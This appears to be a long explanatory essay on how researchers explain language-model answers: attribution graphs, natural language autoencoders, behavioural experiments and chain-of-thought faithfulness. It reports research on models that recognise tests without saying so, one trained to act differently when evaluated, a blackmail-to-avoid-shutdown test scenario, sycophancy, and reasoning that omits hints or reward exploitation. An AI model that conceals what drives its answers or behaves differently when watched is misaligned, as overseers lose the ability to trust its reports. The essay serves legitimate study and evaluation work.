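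Other measurements show how closely the replacement follows the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest replacement for a small 18-layer research model, when run without error terms, chose the same next token as the original for half of a varied set of prompts. They excluded prompts where the original was wrong or highly confident, so the figure is not an average over all text. In a separate test, they changed activations in both models and compared the effects. These were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

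The graphs also don't explain attention, one of the two ways in which a layer updates an activation. They take the model's attention as given, so they show what information it moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to features that were active at option B and marked it as the correct answer, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A clinician who asked a model to choose among four diagnoses could get a graph with the same gap.

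A patient's age may therefore have affected the diagnosis even if it doesn't appear in the graph. Age may have acted through attention or an error term. It may also have suppressed a feature, which the graph would normally omit because it includes only active ones. Lindsey and colleagues similarly think that failing to find a problem in a safety check would be only slight evidence that none exists.

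Researchers have tried the method on medical cases, but they describe these as proofs of concept with textbook symptoms. The method is also slow. When a graph works, a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, before any follow-up experiments, so explaining a hundred diagnoses would take weeks.

### Translating activations into sentences

A faster approach is to have a language model describe the activations in words. In LatentQA, a method from Pan and colleagues, a model learns to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the training data. A user tells a chatbot to construct a paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the researchers record an activation from the conversation. They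 then train another model to use that activation to answer a question about how the chatbot engages the user. The researchers know the right answer because they know the instruction. Karvonen and colleagues, who named these models activation oracles, found that they answer better if they are first trained to reconstruct the text an activation came from.

An oracle lets researchers ask directly about what interests them, such as whether a patient's age is represented. But the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The method also needs examples where researchers already know what an activation contains, and few exist for the states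 they most want to learn about.

The natural language autoencoder, which the same team at Anthropic published in May 2026, needs no questions and no known answers. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. The team trains both to make the following error as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

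error = squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The team therefore starts by training both models on summaries of ordinary text by Claude Opus 4.5, which they instruct to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. It also means the verbaliser starts from another model's guesses about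 what goes on inside a model.

Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the researchers used the method to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect that the training data included prompts translated into English whose responses had been left untranslated, and they later found such data. Methods for explaining a single answer rarely lead to a likely cause in training.

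In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this.

They also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the published example, Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but the descriptions referred to the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions indicated that the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of conversations. In seven of those ten, the model never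 expressed this suspicion in writing.

### What would show that a translation is true

A false description can still help to recover an activation, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The name still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were true.

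The two models could also have developed a private code in which words don't have their ordinary meanings. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions' claims about the input are easy to check against the text. A substantial share were false, and further training didn't reduce that share. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more reliable than those that appeared once. These patterns can help readers interpret the descriptions, but they were found in claims about the input. Claims about what the model was inferring or planning might be more or less accurate, and they can't be checked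 against the text.

To test such claims, the researchers changed the situation and checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. They had Claude rewrite eleven sets of tests to resemble real requests, and signs of test awareness fell or stayed the same in every set. When they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, the signs increased in all six sets they tried. The descriptions therefore probably track something real, but these results don't establish what a given percentage means. In the blackmail test, for example, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own writing did, apparently because the researchers had sampled only fifty positions in each long response.

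A more direct check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme it would normally end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activation at the end of the previous line. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the change worked cleanly only about half the time, and substituting the edited activation directly, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6.

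Even a correct description may include conclusions that the original model never reached, because the verbaliser is itself a large language model and can make its own inferences. For example, if an activation represents a man in his sixties with chest pain, the verbaliser might draw on medical knowledge to add that his age raises the risk of heart disease, even if the original model never made that connection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the method's most worrying weakness. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

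### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue against mechanistic interpretability as a whole in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They say that a large model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a much simpler model. They also argue that any explanation short enough to understand will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They compare explaining a model from its internals to forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere.

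This is a strong argument against expecting a short explanation of everything a model does. Explaining one answer is a smaller task, because it involves only what was active on that input. The steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 fit into a paragraph, even though the whole model is far more complex. But Lindsey and colleagues concede much of the argument when they call complexity their most consistent finding, even for simple prompts. Their paragraph-length accounts describe selected parts of graphs that can have tens of thousands of connections after pruning. A reader can't tell from such an account whether it leaves out something that would matter for the next patient.

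Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2021, researchers reported that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when they tried another set of texts. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that the Chinchilla model used for one task, but those components explained less well how the model did the task when its format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the field's returns as "roughly nonexistent". They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers can use it to detect traits such as honesty and to change them. This approach still involves reading and altering activations, so Hendrycks and Hiscott are objecting to the level of detail at which researchers look inside a model.

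In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of prompt. The probes also needed little compute. The team gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though in an earlier progress update it had listed applying them to larger models as one of its two main goals. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simpler methods could match the autoencoders, including at identifying misleading patterns in data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a good simple alternative.

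These experiments mostly tested detection, where the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools such as probes may be enough to test a hypothesis, but they expect that coming up with the right hypothesis is harder. A researcher looking only for the school method of addition would not have found the steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku used. The negative results therefore weaken the case for using sparse autoencoders as detectors more than the case for using internal analysis to discover what a model does.

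In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda explains that the Google DeepMind team he leads has given up the aim of understanding models completely. It now chooses problems connected to safety and judges its methods by measurable results on current models. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where adding a direction to the activations worked better than complex methods. Researchers who follow the policy of trying the simple method first can still use detailed circuits, but they have to show that the extra detail achieves something.

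Amodei argued in 2025 for much more interpretability research, mainly because he worried that models might become extremely powerful before anyone had a dependable way to examine them. He wrote that testing a model's behaviour is an unreliable way to find deception, because a deceptive model would hide it, and that some decisions, such as those on mortgages, legally require an explanation. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of problems in a model, and was willing to bet that researchers would achieve it within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei has a commercial interest, as he said openly that Anthropic would try to gain an advantage from selling interpretability.

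By late 2026, each position needs some adjustment. The language-switching case makes it hard to argue that looking inside models has had almost no practical benefit. But the tool that helped was the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call a black box rather than a mechanistic method. They also had AI agents investigate a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The natural language autoencoder helped the agents find the root cause, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. This partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, who wanted researchers to work at a higher level. Subhash Kantamneni, who was first author on the negative study of sparse autoencoders, is also a lead author on the natural language autoencoder paper.

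Anthropic set its target for 2027, which is now close, but its published results from May 2026 fall well short of reliable detection. The descriptions contain too many false claims to be relied on without other evidence. Each activation also takes around 500 tokens of text to describe, so researchers can't describe every position in a long conversation. The descriptions are still a practical way to find possibilities that researchers would otherwise have missed. A clinician who already suspects that age affects her model's diagnoses doesn't need that help, because she can change the age and run the model again.

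## Explaining an answer by testing behaviour

Running the model again with a different age is the simplest kind of behavioural test, because only one factor in the input changes. That factor can be almost anything in the text. To test whether models flatter the user, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, had them judge morally ambiguous stories from Reddit, with instructions that framed the story in either the first or the third person. They also checked whether a model's refusals depended on the role the user claimed, such as fiction writer or kindergarten teacher.

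Answers can also vary from run to run, so the researcher has to measure how often the answer changes when the input stays the same.

### Separating the effect of a factor from chance

Suppose the clinician takes 200 patient descriptions and writes two versions of each, one giving the age as 64 and the other as 44. She runs the model once on each version. As a control, she then runs the 64-year-old version a second time. With invented numbers, the results might be:

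| What changed | Same answer | "Yes" became "no" | "No" became "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, from 64 to 44 | 154 | 41 | 5 |
| Nothing | 188 | 7 | 5 |

Changing the age changed 46 of the 200 answers, or 23%. Running the same input twice gave a different answer in 12 cases, or 6%. The 17-percentage-point difference is a rough estimate of how often the age changed the answer.

The direction of the changes is informative too. If age had no effect, about as many answers should switch from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes–no data, checks this using only the pairs whose answers differ:

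statistic = (41 − 5)² / (41 + 5) ≈ 28

McNemar's statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time, so a value of 28 is very strong evidence that the younger age makes "yes" less likely. The same calculation gives 0.3 for the control. The clinician needs both comparisons because McNemar's statistic would be zero if the younger age had turned 23 answers from "yes" to "no" and 23 from "no" to "yes", even though age would plainly be affecting the answers.

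These figures are for 200 patients as a group. To explain the answer for one man, she would run both versions of his description through the model many times. If the answer is "yes" in 19 of 20 runs at age 64 and in 3 of 20 at age 44, then his age strongly affects the model's diagnosis.

She could remove the random draw by having the program always pick the most probable token, but borderline answers might still switch after trivial changes in wording. So a useful second control is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's file number.

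The results from a single pair of inputs can be striking but inconclusive. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. They ran each model only once per input, so random sampling might have contributed to the switch, although this is less likely because Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair.

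### From a horse to language models

Psychologists were using this kind of control long before computers existed. In 1904 a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed able to read, do arithmetic and name the day of the week for a given date, tapping out his answers with a hoof. An expert commission looked for the usual tricks of animal trainers and found none. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes how he then tested the horse by varying whether the questioner knew the answer.

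Hans correctly tapped the number on a card in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner could see it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it. For addition, two people each whispered a number in his ear without hearing the other's. Hans gave the right sum in 3 of 31 trials, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew it. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so tiredness or an unfamiliar procedure could not explain the failures.

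Hans was evidently getting the answers from people, and Pfungst next tried to find out how by fitting the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he couldn't. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been much less clear, because in about a third of them nobody could tell whether the horse had peered round the edge. Counting those trials as "not seen", as the horse's owner did, would have wrongly suggested that Hans didn't need to see anyone. A test of this kind works only if the researcher has actually changed the factor being tested.

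The blinders showed that Hans was responding to a visual signal, but not which one. Pfungst watched the owner closely and noticed that he jerked his head up slightly, without knowing it, when the horse reached the right number of taps. To test whether this was the signal, Pfungst varied the head movement alone. He could control the horse's answers by making the movement deliberately, and Hans failed when he suppressed it.

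In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed studying artificial intelligence systems much as scientists study animals. They noted that companies often keep their code and training data secret, so outsiders may be able to observe only inputs and outputs. They also thought that the engineers who build these systems seldom have training in behavioural experiments. Their framework comes from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, who asked about a behaviour's mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history. Rahwan and colleagues wanted randomised experiments to be central to the field, but expected work on mechanisms to still require methods for interpreting the models.

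*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) applies the experimental methods of psychology to language models. An ordinary benchmark measures how many questions a model gets right, whereas these experiments are designed to show how it reaches its answers, right or wrong. The researcher predicts how a model with a particular ability or internal representation will behave differently from one without it. In one example, language models, like people, reasoned more accurately about believable situations than about abstract or implausible ones, even when the task was purely logical. A model that applied only the rules of logic should have done equally well on both.

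Such inferences depend on ruling out other explanations. One is that a model could pass a test by reproducing text from its training data, a problem that doesn't arise in the same way with animals. Many researchers have copied their questions from published psychology studies, which the models may have seen in training along with the answers. Hagendorff and colleagues, who raise this problem, recommend writing many new versions with different wording, characters and order, because small changes to a prompt can alter the result. A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability either, just as a person who gets an easy sum wrong may still know how to add. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) adds that psychological tasks carry cultural assumptions that may not apply to machines, and calls for combining behavioural experiments with internal analysis.

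Behavioural tests have one main practical advantage, which is that they need no access to a model's weights. Hagendorff and colleagues also point out that these tests are no harder to apply to a very large model than to a small one, whereas tracing circuits is much harder in a large model.

### Testing how models choose job candidates

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) combined a behavioural test with internal analysis. They asked language models whether to interview candidates for a job. Their data included 111 real résumés from people in information technology. They changed only the name and pronouns on each résumé, to suggest a candidate who was Black or white and male or female. Economists had long used résumés matched in this way to study discrimination by employers.

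Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate nearly eliminated bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for short, simple prompts. The four open models they tested showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points between the interview rates of Black and white candidates, averaged across four anti-bias instructions. They then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page and, in some versions, an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

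With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that passages about diversity in Meta's description of its culture caused the bias, but deleting those passages left it about the same size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced bias in the same direction.

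The effect of each added detail also depended on the others. With Meta's description and a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models wrote brief reasoning before answering, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10%. An employer who had tested only the prompt with reasoning could have concluded that the system was fair, then reintroduced the bias by asking it to be more selective.

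In the biased conditions, keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender as a reason in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks then examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, in a setting where it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed when the name and pronouns changed, but its reasoning did not acknowledge either in any of these cases. One résumé described a long career in military IT. The model recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, calling her skills transferable, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing a lack of experience in modern technology companies.

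This is good evidence that the reasoning left out something that affected the decisions. Random switches should go both ways about equally often, so they are unlikely to have caused a consistent gap of 10 points. But a few of the 63 switches might still be random, and in those the model would have had no effect of race or gender to report. So the 63 cases can't each be counted as proof of concealment. Researchers have also tested written reasoning by inserting hints into questions, which makes the missing influence easier to identify.

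Karvonen and Marks next changed the models internally. Using a separate set of artificial examples, they averaged each layer's activations for candidates presented as white and for those presented as Black. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, meaning a pattern of numbers along which the two groups differed. They then altered every activation while the model read the résumé:

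new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If the two groups' averages were 3 and 1 along this direction, every activation would move to 2 along it, whatever the candidate's name, and otherwise stay the same. They did the same for gender.

In the four open models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the résumés gave no names but mentioned a college network. Models had favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can suggest prestige or region as well as race, so the behavioural test alone couldn't show which mattered. The researchers had derived the race direction from other data, so the fact that the method also worked here suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

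The intervention also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Gemma-3 12B accepted 67% of candidates overall, up from 53.5%. Raising the less favoured group to the other's level would have closed its 12-point gap by adding only 6 points to the average, so the intervention must have altered something else in that model's decisions. The results still support the view that the models represented race internally and that this representation influenced whom they selected.

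Karvonen and Marks used models from 2024 and 2025, compared only two racial groups and didn't reproduce a full hiring process, so their figures shouldn't be read as the bias of a current model. The more lasting lesson is that short and realistic prompts both varied a single factor correctly but led to opposite conclusions about whether that factor mattered.

### Problems that further testing can reduce

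More runs deal with random variation, but other problems call for different tests. The most basic problem is that a researcher can vary only what she has thought of. The experts who examined Hans before Pfungst searched for known tricks, which did not include a slight movement of the head. In the hiring study, deleting the passages on diversity ruled out one explanation for the bias but didn't reveal the true one. The researchers could then have deleted other passages one at a time, which takes little effort with a language model. Each such test narrows down the possibilities, though a researcher can never be sure she has listed them all.

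Varying one factor at a time can also miss factors that work together. For example, a model might diagnose heart disease whenever a patient has at least two of three features: chest pain, high cholesterol and an age over sixty. If a patient has all three, a clinician who changes one feature at a time, restoring it before changing the next, will get the answer "yes" every time. She might conclude that none of the features matters, although together they determine the diagnosis. Changing any two at once would change the answer to "no".

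The number of combinations grows quickly, however. A description with 20 yes–no details allows 20 single changes, 190 pairs of changes and more than a million versions in all. Researchers can test a sample of these, but they could easily miss a rare combination that causes a serious error.

Some combinations of details also make no sense. Mayne and colleagues found that one earlier method of changing single details produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast-cancer cases. For instance, raising a woman's age to 75 while still describing her as premenopausal would create a contradiction. If the model's answer changed, the contradiction could be the reason. To avoid this, they compared real records that differed in one or two details. This gives up some control, because when two details differ, a single comparison can't show which of them changed the answer. A researcher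 who wants both realism and control has to look for several records that differ in overlapping ways, and these may not exist for rare kinds of patient.

### Problems that further testing can't remove

Even a perfect record of how a model's answers depend on its inputs may not be enough to identify its mechanism. One model might raise its risk estimate slightly with each year of age, while another applies a cut-off at 50. Both could give the same answers for all the clinician's pairs of 64- and 44-year-olds. A pair aged 70 and 55 might distinguish them, because the second model treats those ages alike. More tests can rule out a mechanism if they include a case where it would give a different answer from the model's.

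Behavioural tests cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same answer to every possible input. For example, they could not distinguish the school method of addition from the one Claude 3.5 Haiku used if both were always correct. The difference is harmless to someone who only uses the answers, but it matters to an engineer who wants to change one step of the computation and to anyone asking whether the model's account of its method is true.

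More often, two mechanisms would give the same answers to everything tested but different answers to something a user asks later. Internal analysis can help by suggesting which inputs would produce different answers, so that testers can try them.

A different difficulty arises if a model can recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so about 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

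Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise a test when asked, using questions selected to bring out each model's ability. A model that can do this won't necessarily consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, but some models clearly do. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models probably recognise tests more often than they mention them, since researchers using natural language autoencoders have found signs of recognition in conversations where the model wrote nothing about a test.

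It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then made it behave during the test as it did with real users by adjusting its activations. The experiment shows that the problem can occur and that internal methods can sometimes get round it, but the researchers had created the behaviour themselves. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

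Evaluators nevertheless take the risk seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the organisation considered its own results unreliable. Repeating the tests wouldn't have helped, because the model could have recognised them again.

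If two versions of an input look equally like a test, a model's recognition of the test can't by itself explain why its answers differ. But that recognition could hide a difference that would appear in real use. In the hiring study, the bias appeared only after the researchers added realistic details, possibly because the short prompts looked more like a test of fairness. The results can't distinguish this from other explanations. Karvonen and Marks note that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is unbiased or only acts that way when it recognises an evaluation.

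The clinician can largely avoid this problem by taking descriptions of real patients, changing only the age, and submitting them through the same system and in the same format as her ordinary requests, so that nothing marks them as a test. A developer who wants to know whether a model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down has no ordinary requests to copy. The developer has to invent a situation, which may be so convenient that the model treats it as a test.

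## How a model's account of its own answer can be wrong

The clinician could ask the model for its reasons instead of designing tests. Researchers have checked whether such replies are true mostly by comparing them with the results of behavioural tests, and have found several kinds of error.

### Where the errors come from

The model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this process has no access to information about how the model reached the answer, so they think an explanation is unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. Their claim about access may be too strong, since attention can carry some of this information forward, but the explanation need not be based on it.

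Later training can make the problem worse. Developers adjust chatbots towards responses that people rate highly, but raters can judge only whether an explanation is clear and sensible, not whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point to sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with or flatter users, which makes explanations more convincing. They cite experiments in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

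Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. This training usually rewards a correct final answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that such training gives the model no incentive to get the intermediate steps right or to write out all of its reasoning.

Some of the computation may also be hard to express in words. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, note that a model computes in many components at once, whereas an explanation is a single sequence of sentences, so the explanation always leaves something out. Even when a short description exists, as for Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition, the model may not have learned to give it.

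Finally, asking for reasons can change the answer. In the hiring study, a racial gap disappeared when the models wrote brief reasoning first. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared a large model's accuracy with and without written reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on algebra problems and lowered it from 71% to 66% on a text-completion test. If a clinician normally asks only for a diagnosis but turns on written reasoning to check the model, she is checking a somewhat different procedure from the one she uses.

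### The inserted-hint experiment

To show that an explanation leaves out something important, a researcher has to know what affected the answer. The easiest way is to insert the influence herself:

1. She asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. She asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. She keeps only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
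4. She checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all changed answers

Researchers usually call this a faithfulness rate, although it covers only one way of being unfaithful.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. In some of their prompts, an authority figure suggested an answer. In others, the position of the correct option followed a pattern across the worked examples. Both shifted the models' answers, but the models' written explanations gave other reasons.

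In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions are unlikely to be due to brevity. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training instead led the models to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

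Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The acknowledgement rates for the five hints that consisted of text were:

| Type of hint | Content | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
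| Metadata | A tag marked as the answer key gives this option | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% |

The sixth type moved the target to the first position without adding any text. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison.

The model was least likely to acknowledge the two hints that put social pressure on it and most likely to acknowledge the two that involved breaking rules. A reader who relied on its reasoning would therefore be more likely to notice that it had used a leaked answer key than that it had deferred to somebody's opinion. Opinions are much more common in ordinary requests. For example, a clinician who writes "I suspect angina" before asking for a diagnosis has given the model a hint without meaning to.

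The rates also varied by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a medical version of the test, in which commercial chatbots did poorly. When a hint pointed to a wrong answer, Claude followed it 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

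### How much the acknowledgement rates depend on the method

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model version may have differed, and he thinks his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. His own data show that the definition can make a very large difference to the score.

He classified every case in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer, rather than just mentioning it. The second method searched for telltale phrases, such as a statement that a professor believes something, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three models then judged the cases with no match. For the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%.

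So the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the two methods differ on whether it showed that the answer relied on his opinion. For example, a chain of thought might note his opinion and then argue for C on grounds that look independent. A reader would learn that the hint was there but not that it decided the answer. Whether that counts as honest reporting depends on what the reader needs to know, and a single percentage doesn't show which standard was used.

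Chance can also distort the rates. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers might have moved to the hinted option anyway. In a hypothetical case, if a hint appears to change 20% of a model's answers, but 3% of all its answers would have moved to the same option without the hint, then the model had no influence to acknowledge in 15% of the apparent changes. Running the unhinted question several times, as in the test of the patient's age, would show how large this error is.

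### Whether the written reasoning affects the answer

Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same but altered the model's written reasoning, then checked whether the final answer changed. In one of their examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population have at least four. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%. Continuing from the altered text, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer in this case depended on the written steps.

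In one study, researchers cut a model's written reasoning short to test whether its answers depended on that reasoning. This changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the model simply benefited from having more tokens over which to compute, but accuracy did not improve. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the original wording didn't carry hidden information that helped the model answer.

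On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 175 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning less often than one with 13 billion. Lanham and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that larger models give less faithful reasoning. But a model that already gets a question right is unlikely to change its answer, whatever reasoning it writes. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that a normalised version of this measure of how often answers change followed the models' accuracy so closely that it seemed too crude to capture faithfulness.

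Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning can be accurate without affecting the answer. Their results are better evidence of when the written steps affect the answer than of whether those steps are accurate. When a diagnosis is easy for the model, the written reasoning probably doesn't affect the answer.

### Errors in ordinary questions

An inserted hint is artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions in answers to plain factual questions. They asked models to compare two things, then asked again with the two swapped. One pair was the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said in 198 of 200 runs that the river was not south of the salt flat. But when the two were swapped, it wrongly said in 126 of 200 runs that the salt flat was not south of the river.

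The published explanations for the two answers look reasonable when read separately. The first is that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. The second is that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. If the model had applied either standard to both questions, at least one explanation would have been different.

Arcuschin and colleagues put 4,834 such pairs to 15 leading models and one model without the later training, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other, leaned towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type, and made its errors in the direction of that lean. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs,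 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

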